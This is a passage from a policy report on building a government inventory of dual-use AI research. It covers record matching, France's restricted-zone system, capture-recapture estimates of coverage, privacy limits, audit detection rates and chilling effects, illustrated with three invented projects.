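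Public records also appear late, with delays that vary by source. A grant abstract may be public within weeks of the award, but it describes only a plan. The preprint may follow a year or two later, and the journal version later still, before TIM Dual-Use adds it in its next half-yearly update. Hung treats even the 2025 totals for AI papers as provisional because of indexing delays. Such delays hardly matter for measuring the growth of a field, but they may make the map useless for preventing the release of a dangerous model.

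### Looking for the three projects

Project A's university laboratory would be easy to find, since it has a public grant abstract and will publish papers. TIM Dual-Use does not include American grants, and its queries might miss an enzyme design paper that never mentions a pathogen. A classifier built to find protein design models would probably find the paper, along with hundreds of harmless ones. To sort them, analysts would most need to know whether the training data included viruses that infect people. That information is more likely to be in the methods section than in the abstract, so they would have to read the full paper or look at the files that come with the model.

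The drone startup in project B has no publications, patents or grants, so a search for its work would return nothing. Its founders may still appear if they wrote papers on recognising vehicles as students. A map of computer vision research would then show their names, their old university and an abrupt end to their publications. An official could compare those names with the directors listed on the company's Form D, but it would be hard to do this for every graduate who takes a job in industry, and most of them are doing nothing of concern.

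Project C's student publishes everything, so a search like Happe and Cito's could find the agent from its preprint. Their census would include the agent only if it carries out attacks, not if it just reports flaws in a program, although an attacker might find that just as useful. TIM Dual-Use could miss the preprint until a journal or conference published it. Its keywords for intrusion software include "malware" and "intrusion detection system", which would probably also bring in much defensive research. If the student releases the code with the preprint, the inventory can record where the code is and who wrote it.

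## Joining the records, estimating the gaps and guarding the list

The same laboratory can appear under its university's name in a grant database, its professor's name on a preprint, and a technology transfer office's name in a patent application. An analyst has to establish that these records describe the same team before anyone can count them or notice that two of them contradict each other.

### Matching people, firms and projects

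Shared identifiers make joining records much easier. Many funders and journals ask researchers for an ORCID, a free personal number that stays the same when they change jobs. Organisations that apply for US federal grants need a Unique Entity ID, while the Securities and Exchange Commission assigns a different number to companies that file a Form D. Project B would therefore have a number in only one of these systems. Models have no common identifier. An analyst could compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, but any further training would change it.

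France has solved the problem of joining records for one kind of entry, its *zones à régime restrictif* (restricted zones), which are areas of laboratories and companies that outsiders need permission to enter. Under the *Instruction interministérielle relative à la mise en œuvre du dispositif de protection* (2025), the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, the SGDSN, gives each zone a code. For example, 75F25ZRR3 is zone 3 at the 25th institution on the research ministry's list, in Paris (département 75). Before issuing a code, the SGDSN checks that no other ministry has designated the same zone. It never reuses the number of an institution that has left the list.

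Where records share no identifier, software compares names, addresses and dates. It gives each pair a score, in which a match on a rare surname counts for more than a match on a common one. The software merges high-scoring pairs and keeps low-scoring pairs separate, and a person checks those in between. A missed match only leaves a duplicate, but a false match can make a scientist appear to have someone else's ties to a weapons laboratory. Chinese researchers face a higher risk of this because many different Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet. The inventory should therefore link the original records and never overwrite them, so that officials can undo a mistake.

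Subject categories need matching too. The Chaudfontaine Group's *Analyzing Strategic Trade Compliance Tools* (2023), a review by specialists in trade controls, criticises a European Commission portal for using customs codes without connecting them to the codes on the EU's dual-use list, so an exporter could look up a product's tariffs there without learning about its export controls. An inventory would have the same problem if one agency filed project B's software under computers and another filed it under aviation.

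### Tiers, expiry dates and appeals

Officials also need to know which entries to look at first. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute runs a tracker of Chinese universities and defence institutes that puts each one in a single risk tier, from low to very high. According to the Chaudfontaine Group, the tier depends on an institution's security credentials, whether it is on an entity list, and any past espionage or export violations. A single tier is easy to use but doesn't show the reason for the rating.

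French officials score a laboratory separately, from 0 to 3, on each of four risks: damage to the economy, help to another country's conventional forces, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and terrorism. Under this system, Project B might score 2 for foreign military use and 0 for terrorism, and officials could sort the list by the risk that concerns them.

The French cut-off is a worse model. Any laboratory with a total score above zero becomes a "protected unit", so one point for economic damage is enough. In the Conseil National des Universités' *Motion relative aux Zones à Régime Restrictif (ZRR)* (2026), computer scientists objected that the economic criterion for the zones covers much of computing research.

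Entries should also lapse unless someone confirms them. A French permit to enter a zone lasts at most five years, but the zone continues until a minister abolishes it. Five years would be far too long for an AI tool, given how new most of the finalists in RAND's index were. Yearly renewal seems about right for the highest tier. When an entry lapses, the office could delete the names and keep only a count to follow trends.

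People can contest an entry only if they know about it. French experts may discuss a laboratory's scores with its director, but if an institution refuses someone access to a zone, that person gets no reasons and has two months to appeal to the administration or a court. Le Snesup (2025), the magazine of a university teachers' union, objects that without reasons nobody can understand the problem or fix it. A parliamentary office recommended an internal appeal procedure in 2019 but, according to the magazine, never followed up.

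The inventory would be fairer if the office sent each team the factual part of its entry, such as its partners and training data, and let someone outside the office rule on disputes. Officials would probably insist on withholding intelligence about foreign partners, which is also the information a team would find hardest to correct.

### The three projects across ten sources

The next table compares the three invented projects with the main US sources. "Nothing" means that the source would normally have no record.

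| Source | A: biological design tool | B: drone software | C: flaw-finding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology research reviews | Negative attestation with the grant proposal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deemed-export licences | Nothing | Only if it hires a foreign engineer and its code is controlled | Nothing |
| Defence grant files | Only with a defence grant | Nothing | Only if the supervisor has a defence grant |
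| Universities' foreign gift reports | Only if a foreign source pays $250,000 or more | Nothing | Nothing |
| Patent secrecy screening | Only with a patent application | Nothing | Nothing |
| Form D | Nothing | Company name, directors and money raised | Nothing |
| Foreign investment screening | Nothing | Only if a foreign investor files | Nothing |
| Small-business grants | Nothing | Only if it applies | Nothing |
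| Frontier AI laws | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Public papers, patents and grants | Grant abstract, then papers | Perhaps the founders' student papers | Preprint and code, after release |

Only four of the 30 boxes contain a record that doesn't depend on some further event, such as a new hire or a patent application. Each project has at least one of these records, so a perfect merger of the files would include all three projects, but it would not mark any of them as a concern. Project A's attestation classes it as harmless, project B's Form D doesn't mention drones, and project C's preprint comes out at the same time as the code.

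Joining records mostly adds detail about teams that were already visible. Project A's entry improves most, because its attestation and its papers can share a grant number. Project B has only one sparse record, which cannot be reliably joined to any other.

Coverage would differ in other countries. In Britain, investment screening could add project B, and the certificate scheme for foreign researchers could add project A.

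### Estimating what both lists miss

Comparing two overlapping lists can show what share of real work an inventory covers, which three invented projects cannot. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose analysts find 120 relevant projects in grant files and 90 in published papers, with 45 on both lists. The papers led them to 45 of the 120 grant-funded projects, or 37.5%. If papers reveal the same share of all relevant projects, then 90 is 37.5% of the total:

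120 × 90 / 45 = 240

Together, the lists contain 165 different projects (120 + 90 − 45), about 69% of an estimated total of 240, which leaves an estimated 75 on neither list. Chance alone could move the estimated total by about 40 in either direction.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a project on one list is no more and no less likely than any other to be on the other. Grants and papers break this assumption, because university teams that win grants also tend to publish. Lists that favour the same visible projects overlap too much, which makes the estimated total too low and the gap look smaller than it is. In this invented case, the overall counts are the same as before:

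| Type of project | In grant files | In papers | In both | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 80 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Company | 40 | 40 | 5 | 320 |
| All | 120 | 90 | 45 | 420 |

The formula still gives 240, but there are 420 projects, and 255 of them are on neither list. Analysts can correct this by estimating the groups separately. This gives 80 × 50 / 40 = 100 university projects and 40 × 40 / 5 = 320 company projects. The company figure rests on only five matches, so if the software missed one, the estimate would rise to 400. Separate estimates also leave out any startup that has no chance of appearing on either list.

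The estimate can also be far too high if the lists cover different kinds of organisation, as a list of university grants and a list of investment filings would, because they would hardly overlap. Failing to recognise duplicates also raises the estimate. If analysts missed nine of the 45, they would calculate a total of 300.

A random sample makes a better second list because a team's visibility doesn't affect whether it is included. Officials could pick university departments and companies at random and question every team in them. If they found 40 relevant projects, of which 22 were already in the inventory, its coverage would be about 55%. Forty projects is a small sample, but the estimate would still be more trustworthy than one from two lists of the same well-known laboratories.

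### A central register, local records or a survey

The most obvious design is a central register to which every team reports. Officials can search it in minutes, and the law can require teams to report regardless of who funds them. France has used this design for one narrow field, inertial confinement fusion, which also has uses in nuclear weapons science. Under a 1980 decree, anyone planning research in this field must declare it to the government, and publicly funded projects need the prime minister's permission. A duty like this works when researchers can easily tell whether it applies to them, as fusion scientists can. It would work less well for "dual-use AI" because researchers would find it harder to tell whether their work counts.

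The alternative is to leave detailed records with the institutions and let officials inspect them, which is largely how the French zones work. The government publishes a deliberately general list of protected scientific sectors, and public laboratories in those sectors send information about their work to their ministry. Each year the research ministry selects laboratories to assess. A panel of scientists and security officials scores them, partly from a questionnaire the laboratories fill in, and the ministry may then create zones in the most sensitive ones.

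An institution with a zone must control entry to it, including remote access to its computer network. This matters for AI because a thief can copy a model's weights without entering the building. The institution also keeps a log of visitors for five years, which the ministry can consult on request, and asks for the ministry's opinion before signing certain foreign agreements. The SGDSN holds only a non-public directory of the zones and a database of access requests. Ministries keep registers of the foreign collaborations they examine, listing the partner, country and subject of each.

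The design gives the state an index without requiring it to store every laboratory's details, but the index is growing quickly. France had 931 zones at 66 institutions in 2024, according to Le Snesup. Ministers had created 201 in 2023, and another 150 to 200 were waiting. In April 2026 Bénard, Bourouaha and colleagues (2026) asked for a government report on the zones' expansion in *Amendement N° 636*. In their explanatory note, published by the Assemblée nationale, they cite a union's statement that Inria, the national computing research institute, planned to turn all its research centres into zones during 2026. Parliament rejected the amendment. If whole institutes become zones, officials will learn little from the directory about which teams matter, though the risk scores may help.

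A French version of project A could well be in a zone. So could project C, if the student worked in a computing laboratory. The student could probably still publish the agent, because the rules generally do not restrict publication. Project B would probably be outside a zone, since private companies generally join by agreement. The state can, however, require a zone as a condition of granting a subsidy or approving a foreign investment.

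In 2026 the French government also proposed a list of people. Under Article 19 of its draft military planning law, ministers would identify researchers with sensitive skills, based on employers' proposals. These researchers would have to declare any plan to do paid work for a foreign entity in a protected field. *Amendement N°AE2* (Le Grip, 2026), which a committee adopted, raised the maximum prison term in the article from three years to five. An advisory council on higher education voted 53 to 6 against the measures, according to Le Snesup (2026), which argued that universities were not competent to compile such lists. Unlike a list of projects, a list of people could be used to track an engineer who leaves project B for a foreign rival. But it puts people under suspicion because of what they know, regardless of what they are working on.

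The third design, a periodic survey, is the cheapest to maintain because it needs no permanent reporting system. NIH's 2025 search for dangerous pathogen research took only weeks. Survey results also go out of date within weeks, but a survey can reach teams missing from existing records, and one that sampled at random would measure how much the other records miss.

The best arrangement probably combines a short central index of teams and contacts, detailed records kept at the institutions, and a small random survey every year. Companies without a compliance office would need to file their few details directly with the body that runs the index.

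### Laws that keep the files apart

The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars US agencies from sharing records about a citizen or permanent resident, even with each other, without that person's consent. One exception allows "routine uses" that are compatible with the reason the information was collected. That exception may not cover using a grant applicant's CV to build a list of scientists whose research could be dangerous.

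Business records have their own protections. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 shields licence applications from public release. It provides for sharing among agencies with enforcement duties, but compiling an inventory does not obviously count as enforcement. Companies that answer a compulsory survey under the Defense Production Act can ask for confidential treatment, and an official who wilfully discloses protected answers risks up to a year in prison. The Census Bureau also surveys companies about their research spending, but the law allows only statistical use of the replies, so the government cannot take any company's name from them for its inventory.

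These limits exist because companies are more likely to answer candidly if nobody can use the answers against them. Congress could still allow a narrow exception that named the agencies, the fields they could share and the permitted uses. France did something similar in 2022 with a decree specifically authorising the database of requests to enter its zones. For voluntary reports, Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest agreements that would bar agencies from using the information in antitrust cases and protect it from disclosure to third parties.

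Estimating coverage requires much less sharing. Two agencies could use the same secret key to turn their identifiers into codes and send only the codes to a third party, which would count the matches. The formula uses just three totals, so neither agency would have to show the other a name. They might still need legal permission.

### The list as a target

An inventory that helps officials find sensitive work would also help anyone trying to steal it. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which handled background checks on federal employees, announced that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people. An inventory of AI research would be much smaller, but it would save a foreign intelligence service the work of deciding which laboratories to attack.

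Entries that are harmless alone can be sensitive together. One might show that a laboratory has trained a model on viral data, another that it keeps the weights on a university server, and a third that the engineer who runs the server has just left. Each fact might already be public, but together they would help someone plan to steal the weights. The whole list would also show which fields the government had failed to notice.

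France's secrecy rules show how hard it is to hide even a laboratory's presence on a list. A zone's status and risk scores are restricted information, and the government does not publish the order creating it in the official journal. But the law forbids unauthorised entry, so people have to know where the boundary is, and the institution must post the order at the main entrance and put up signs, visible even at night, at every way in. Le Snesup published a photograph of the entrance to one such zone, a computing laboratory in Avignon. The risk scores are easier to keep secret than the location and probably more useful to a thief.

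The safest way to protect the details a thief would most want is not to collect them. Kraprayoon and colleagues would leave a model's architecture, training data and training methods out of capability reports. For biological tools, however, omitting the training data would remove one of the best clues to how dangerous a tool is. A reasonable compromise would be to record only whether the tool was trained on viral data. Officials could sort entries by that answer, but would have to visit the laboratory to learn which viruses the data covered.

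If each analyst could see only one field or region of the list, a breach such as a stolen password would expose less, but analysts might miss that a biology laboratory and a robotics startup had the same foreign investor. To catch such links, a few senior staff could have wider access, with the system logging every search.

Removing names gives stronger protection and leaves enough information to show how fast a field is growing. Officials who want to visit a laboratory or warn it about theft would need the names, so the office would have to store them separately.

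The general inventory of research need not be secret. SGDSN's *Protection du potentiel scientifique et technique* (2012), a presentation given when France was setting up its present system, describes a public national inventory of research at doctoral level and above, organised by ministry and lead institution. Publishing such a broad catalogue reveals little sensitive information, as long as the ratings are kept elsewhere. RAND followed similar reasoning when it published its index without naming the tools.

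### Who would run it

In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists published an early-warning proposal that gives some idea of the office required. In it, Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed a coordinator with 15 staff and $8 million a year, including $6 million for staff and $1.5 million for technology. They expected 100 to 1,000 reports, which works out at $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Specialised working groups would then handle the dangers. The Energy Department, for example, would lead on nuclear weapons.

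An office of that size could probably manage a modest inventory as well. In the earlier example of a country with 20,000 AI projects, one person could read the flagged files in about eight weeks. Questioning teams, handling appeals and protecting the database would take longer.

Too many reports could still overwhelm the coordinator. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the longer study behind the proposal, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) warn that companies unsure what to report may send in everything to avoid liability. Many of the experts they interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The study also works through a case much like project A, in which improvements to an open-source biological design tool make it meaningfully better at designing pathogens. A coordinator that received reports over time could follow the tool's progress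 while other agencies prepared countermeasures.

Their preferred host was Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. It has the licence files and experience with compulsory surveys, but it also investigates exporters, so project B's founders might hesitate to describe their software to an agency that could penalise them. The alternatives included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already shares threat information with companies, and the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute is part of NIST, which is not a regulator, so companies might worry less about reporting to it.

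NIST cannot compel a startup to answer, but the bureau, which is in the same department, can. The bureau could send the questionnaires and NIST could keep the replies, as long as Congress barred the bureau's investigators from searching them without a court order.

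## How work escapes the record, and what audits can catch

A project can be missing from an inventory because someone made a mistake, carefully described it so that no category seemed to apply, or lied. Better forms can prevent many of the mistakes. Careful descriptions require questions that are more factual, and lies require investigators and penalties. If an office treats every missing project as a lie, its investigators will spend their time on clerical errors.

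The Education Department's register of foreign gifts and contracts contains many apparent mistakes. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *FSA's Oversight of Section 117 Reporting Requirements* (2025) found 617 entries that universities had marked as conditional without describing the conditions. In almost 98% of these, the university had then answered "no" to every question that defines a condition, so there was probably nothing to describe. Several universities also chose North Korea from the menu, apparently meaning South Korea. Automatic checks and clearer country names would fix most of these problems without requiring proof of intent.

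Careful wording is harder to deal with because every statement may be true. Project B's founders could accurately call their product "object recognition for aerial images". If asked on a form whether the software is military, they can describe its civilian uses. Questions about which objects the software recognises and who has asked to buy it are harder to answer misleadingly.

Outright concealment usually involves a false statement to someone. In 2019 a jury convicted Yi-Chi Shih, an adjunct professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, over a scheme to send chips with military uses to China. An associate had obtained the chips by posing as a domestic customer, a deception that no redesigned form would have prevented.

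### Why people avoid the forms

Researchers can keep a project off a list by describing it by its civilian use, which takes almost no effort because most dual-use research has a real one. Other ways of staying off a list take different amounts of effort, and some are legal.

A team that gives up federal money can escape most of the duties that come with it, and a team that moves abroad may escape the rest. Neither has to make a false statement, so an audit would find nothing wrong. Only a rule that covers research regardless of its funding would reach the first team, and probably no domestic rule would reach the second. Private money is often hard to find, and moving controlled technology abroad may require a licence, but a stricter rule could still shorten the US list without reducing the amount of risky research.

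Partners can also divide a project so that each part looks harmless. One university might train a protein model while a company abroad collects the viral data for it. The U.S. Department of Education's *Institutional Compliance with Section 117 of the Higher Education Act of 1965* (2020) describes a similar problem with money, in which universities receive foreign funds through related foundations and overseas units. The department now collects donors' names and addresses, partly to add up payments from the same source. The people compiling an inventory could similarly ask each partner to name the others and describe the whole project.

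The fundamental research exclusion gives teams a reason to publish, because a team can avoid needing an export licence by making its tool public. This is a bad incentive when the tool has dangerous capabilities, since anyone can then get it, but publishing does leave a public record.

The simplest way to keep work off the record is to attest that nothing applies. A vague definition makes this fairly safe, because investigators have to show more than a wrong answer. Under the False Claims Act, which the Justice Department uses against grant recipients (Jenny 2026, *Statement for the Record*), the government must prove at least reckless disregard for the truth, not just negligence. Greene and colleagues found that experts disagree widely about which work is of concern, so a researcher who answered "no" in bad faith could probably find a respectable expert who agreed. Factual questions leave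 much less room for this defence.

### Billions in unreported foreign money

The largest documented gap in university reporting concerns foreign gifts and contracts. Universities have had to disclose them since 1986, but for decades the U.S. Department of Education did not check the reports. The department began opening investigations in June 2019 and had 12 by October 2020. Universities then reported $6.5 billion that they had left out, more than the $5.2 billion in foreign gifts and contracts that the department counted for all of 2025. About 60 institutions filed for the first time. Yale had reported nothing for four years, and Case Western Reserve University had reported nothing for 12.

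The department accused universities of hiding their donors. It pointed out that those under investigation had records of individual foreign contributions of $100 or less, which made bad bookkeeping an unlikely explanation. But the department had explicitly allowed anonymous foreign gifts in 2004, and a university that has never heard from a regulator may stop paying attention to a form. The $6.5 billion is evidence of how much a neglected register can miss, but not of how much was hidden on purpose. It also includes every kind of foreign money, most of which presumably had nothing to do with dual-use AI.

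Enforcement then weakened. The department's legal office had eight people on these investigations until January 2021. When the student aid office took over, most of the work fell to two people, one of whom also ran a team responsible for campus safety rules. They relied on tips and news reports. Seven of the 19 investigations opened before the handover were still unfinished in February 2025. The White House budget office declined to add foreign gifts to universities' annual audits, and auditors doubted they could get a complete list of gifts to test.

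According to Ropes & Gray's *Department of Education Partners with Department of State on HEA Section 117* (2026), an April 2025 executive order made universities' certifications about foreign money material under the False Claims Act, and the State Department now helps with enforcement.

### Settlements over grant applications

Funders have also found foreign support that was missing from grant applications. Stanford paid $1.9 million over proposals that allegedly left out foreign support for 12 faculty members, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stanford University Agrees to Pay $1.9 Million to Resolve Allegations*. The department also announced a $313,574 settlement over one scientist at the University at Albany. According to Jenny, a hospital paid $7.6 million in 2024 to resolve allegations that it had not told NIH about a lead researcher's foreign support.

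Ohio State University has twice settled federal claims over professors' foreign ties. In 2022 it paid $875,689 in a case involving one professor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ohio State University Pays Over $875,000 to Resolve Allegations*. The second case, which ended in August 2026, better shows how records fail. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, the government contends that C.K. Shum, a climate scientist, had listed his positions at Chinese institutions in annual reports to his department since at least 2014. The university's grant applications to NASA and the National Science Foundation did not mention them. The university learned in 2019 that he belonged to a Chinese talent programme, but told the agencies only in 2023.

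Ohio State agreed to pay $2.1 million and denies the allegations. A spokesperson told Higher Ed Dive that the university had voluntarily reported the professor's ties and cooperated throughout. If the government's account is right, the professor disclosed many of the ties to the university, which did not pass the information on. Comparing two sets of files it already had would have revealed the problem years earlier.

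### The Roth case

John Reece Roth, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for breaking export rules. According to the appeal court's opinion, *United States v. Roth* (Martin, 2011), he was a consultant on an Air Force project to develop plasma devices that would help control small military drones. He wanted a Chinese doctoral student on the team. The company with the contract objected, so an American student worked at the company with the controlled data while the Chinese student worked at the university without it. The separation failed when the Chinese student gained access to the company's weekly reports.

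Roth later proposed an Iranian student as the replacement and asked a university administrator for support. The administrator sent Roth to the export control officer. He told the officer that the research was in the public domain, but the officer concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it to China. He travelled there in 2006 with a printed project report and with controlled files on a memory stick and a laptop. Nobody opened the files during the trip.

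A jury convicted Roth on all 17 counts, and the judge sentenced him to 48 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. On appeal he argued that the data was not military because the next tests would use a commercially available aircraft. The court rejected this argument because the project's final goal was to put the devices on military drones. An inventory could apply the same test by recording each project's final goal as well as the team's work this year.

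The warnings mattered because a person who believes in good faith that an export is legal does not commit this crime. Roth could be convicted without knowing that the data was on a particular list, as long as he knew his conduct was unlawful. An advisory office that records its advice therefore helps honest researchers avoid mistakes and makes it harder for others to claim ignorance later. The export officer also learned of Roth's plans because Roth himself asked for help.

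### How common such cases are

NIH publishes the best figures. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations about 721 scientists between 2017 and June 2026. NIH contacted institutions about 273 of them. It found a serious violation, such as undisclosed grants or patents, in 236 of these cases and no violation in ten.

American universities employ 394,534 researchers, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Headcount and FTEs of R&D personnel at higher education institutions*. The 236 serious cases, spread over more than eight years, equal about six for every 10,000 of these researchers. The comparison is rough because many university researchers never receive NIH money, and some of the NIH cases came from hospitals and independent institutes. If a tenth of the researchers had NIH grants, the rate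 would be about six per 1,000.

These are also only the cases that NIH found. NIH contacted institutions only after it had a reason for concern, so the high share of serious violations (86%) does not suggest that most scientists hide things. The violations involve money and affiliations, and there is no comparable count of researchers who misdescribed a dangerous AI tool, because few rules yet require anyone to describe one.

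Criminal cases are much rarer. The 273 cases led to three convictions and three civil settlements. The usual consequence was losing a place on NIH grants, which happened to 179 scientists.

### What a random audit would catch

The July 2026 life-science policy lets the third-party review body audit up to 25% of negative attestations at random each year. Suppose an audit recognises a false attestation 60% of the time. The chance of catching one in a given year is then:

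0.25 × 0.60 = 15%

Someone who makes a false attestation every year for three years has a 39% chance of getting caught at least once (1 − 0.85^3).

The three-year figure assumes that each audit is a fresh chance to notice a false attestation. If 40% of false attestations are so well written that no auditor would recognise them, the three-year chance of detection falls to about 35%, and no number of repeat audits would raise it above 60%. A researcher who attests once for a three-year grant may enter the audit draw only once, which leaves the chance of detection at 15%. The policy allows the body to audit at most 25% of attestations a year. If it audited 5%, the yearly chance of detection would be 3%.

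Which figure applies may depend on staffing. With 10,000 negative attestations a year, auditing a quarter of them at half a day each would take five or six full-time staff.

Random audits can also show how common false answers are. If 2,500 audits found 15 false attestations but missed 40% of the false ones they examined, the sample would contain about 25, or 1%. Officials could then estimate that the full 10,000 attestations included about 100 false ones.

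The audit can catch only answers that are false under the policy's definitions. Project A's negative attestation is truthful, so auditors cannot detect the project however many files they read.

### Penalties, whistleblowers and better targeting

Suppose a false attestation wins a laboratory a $500,000 grant. If the only penalty is repayment, a 15% risk of being penalized costs the laboratory $75,000 on average, so lying is profitable. Under the False Claims Act, the government can collect three times its damages. If a court counted the whole grant as damages, the expected cost would rise to $225,000, which is still less than the grant. The 2026 policy adds a ban on federal life-science funding of up to five years. A five-year ban would cost $2.5 million for a laboratory that would otherwise have won $500,000 a year. The expected cost of both penalties would then be $600,000, which is more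 than the grant.

In practice, penalties are often smaller. Jenny acknowledges that damages can be hard to measure when the government received the research it paid for. Ohio State's second payment was all restitution, and the agreement left open any False Claims Act liability. A funding ban also matters little to a scientist who is about to join a startup.

Severe penalties can discourage people from correcting honest mistakes, so an inventory needs a safe way to correct them. Self-disclosures made up about 13% of NIH cases from 2018 and 2019 and 57% of cases since. Although one cancer centre made a fifth of all self-disclosures, the increase suggests that institutions come forward when they expect checks. The Justice Department also gives credit for cooperation, as it did in its $15 million settlement with the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute over NIH grants.

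That case included a whistleblower's claim, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Whistleblowers can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, or between $2.25 million and $4.5 million in a case of that size. Most have been insiders, but Jenny reports that a growing number are outsiders who analyse public data. If a whistleblower had a 10% chance of exposing a false attestation each year, independently of the audits, the yearly chance of detection would rise from 15% to 23.5%. Project B's employees would not be eligible for such a reward, because the company has taken no federal money.

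Officials can also use risk to choose which attestations to audit. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 attestations are false, and that a screening method puts 60 of those in a high-risk group of 1,500. The office audits the whole group and uses its remaining 1,000 audits on a random sample of the rest. The next table uses these invented figures and the same 60% recognition rate.

| Method | Chance of detection in one year | Over three years |
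|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 25% | 15% | 39% |
| Random audit of 25%, plus whistleblowers | 23.5% | 55% |
| Targeted audit, high-risk group | 60% | 94% |
| Targeted audit, everyone else | 7% | 20% |

With the same 2,500 audits, targeting would find about 39 false attestations instead of 15. But a researcher who works out how to stay in the low-risk group is less likely to be caught than before, so the office should keep its criteria private and change them occasionally. The office also needs the random sample to find kinds of evasion that the risk screen misses. The policy's wording covers only random audits, but funding agencies must review the attestations for every proposal they are considering and could apply the risk screen then.

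### Whether evasion makes an inventory pointless

Sceptics can argue that an inventory will miss the people officials most need to find. A founder who secretly sells to a sanctioned army will not fill in the form, while hundreds of harmless laboratories will, and officials may then assume the list is complete because it is long.

Most teams have no reason to hide their work. Project A's laboratory wants grants, students and citations, all of which require it to tell people what it does. Even if NIH had found only a tenth of the serious violations, the total would be well under 1% of university researchers. If 1% of teams lied, it would hardly affect an estimate of how many can build a certain kind of tool, or a programme that offers laboratories security advice.

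People who lie have to keep their stories consistent across several records. Almost half of the 273 NIH cases began when staff noticed that grant documents did not match published materials, while 19% came from the FBI. When Education Department lawyers compared a few universities' foreign gift reports with their tax forms, one official saw "a tremendous amount of inconsistency". The department is also developing a model to predict which universities probably have foreign money to report but have reported none.

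Of the roughly 5,500 institutions in the federal student aid programmes, about 265 reported foreign money in the period that ended in January 2024. Nobody can tell how many of the others had nothing to report. The inspector general recommended that every institution certify its compliance each year, and the student aid office agreed that certifications covering those with nothing to report could help. An inventory should require the same annual certification from every department and company in its chosen fields, so that auditors can check a signed "nothing to report" against other records instead of having to interpret a missing form.

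The sceptics are right that audits will miss the most determined evaders. An audit needs at least two records to compare, and project B has only a sparse Form D. Someone who tells every office the same lie leaves no mismatch to find. No inventory should promise to catch such people. That is a job for intelligence officers and criminal investigators, but an inventory could make their search easier. If officials already know the 40 companies that openly build target recognition software, an unlisted company that hires the same kinds of engineers and rents the same test ranges will stand out. This would not help with project C, whose student needs only a laptop and an account with a model vendor.

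## Chilling effects and costs

Most researchers on an inventory would have nothing to hide, but its rules could still change what they do. They might lose time to paperwork, avoid grants for fear of prosecution over a mistake, leave a field that has become controversial, stop working with foreign colleagues, or publish later. Some evidence supports each of these effects, but most of it comes from rules much harsher than an inventory.

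### Paperwork

US laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories to register certain dangerous pathogens, guard them, and submit staff names for government vetting. Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and the Ebola virus before and after these laws. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws did not cover. The first two columns of figures in this table come from their study, as reported by Morse (2015) in *Pathogen Security*.

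| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by | Relative to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 | 1 |

The cost of an anthrax paper relative to a control paper almost quadrupled. The laws probably don't explain the whole increase. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research the scientists were doing, or for the rising price of laboratory animals and high-containment experiments. Funding also grew after the 2001 anthrax attacks, and a sudden, large increase in funding may well produce fewer papers per dollar.

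Interviews suggest that biosecurity rules slowed people down. An Army virologist told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that clearance to enter her highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998, but that by 2010 new staff waited six to nine months just to start training at a lower level. However, the number of papers rose, and some of the predicted harm never happened. According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010), there was no mass exodus of scientists, and no small group of institutions came to control access to the field.

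The DURC reviews of risky biology were much less burdensome than the pathogen rules. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, interviewed scientists and compliance staff about both. One researcher estimated that the pathogen rules took up 20% to 25% of his time. Most institutions spent little on the DURC policies beyond staff time, partly because their biosafety committees already reviewed such work. The interviews can't show how common either experience was. Six years after the first DURC policy, Berger and colleagues also found little or no quantitative data on indirect effects such as abandoned research. The government had never systematically evaluated the policy's effect on costs or discoveries.

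### Fear of prosecution

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter Chinese economic espionage. By early 2022, when the department dropped the name, it had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. Many of the cases concerned Chinese ties that scientists had not disclosed in grant applications. One defendant was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

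*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Faculty in engineering and computer science were especially likely to say so.

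The respondents' reasons matter most for an inventory. Of the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 66% worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. An attestation backed by the False Claims Act could cause the same fear of liability in someone whose research is harmless, even though the act does not punish innocent mistakes.

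The percentages are probably too high, because the respondents were volunteers and the survey was for an organisation founded in response to Chen's case. Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the initiative's effect. Many more scientists think about leaving than actually leave. The number of scientists returning to China had been rising for years before 2018, and it remained very small compared with the number who stayed.

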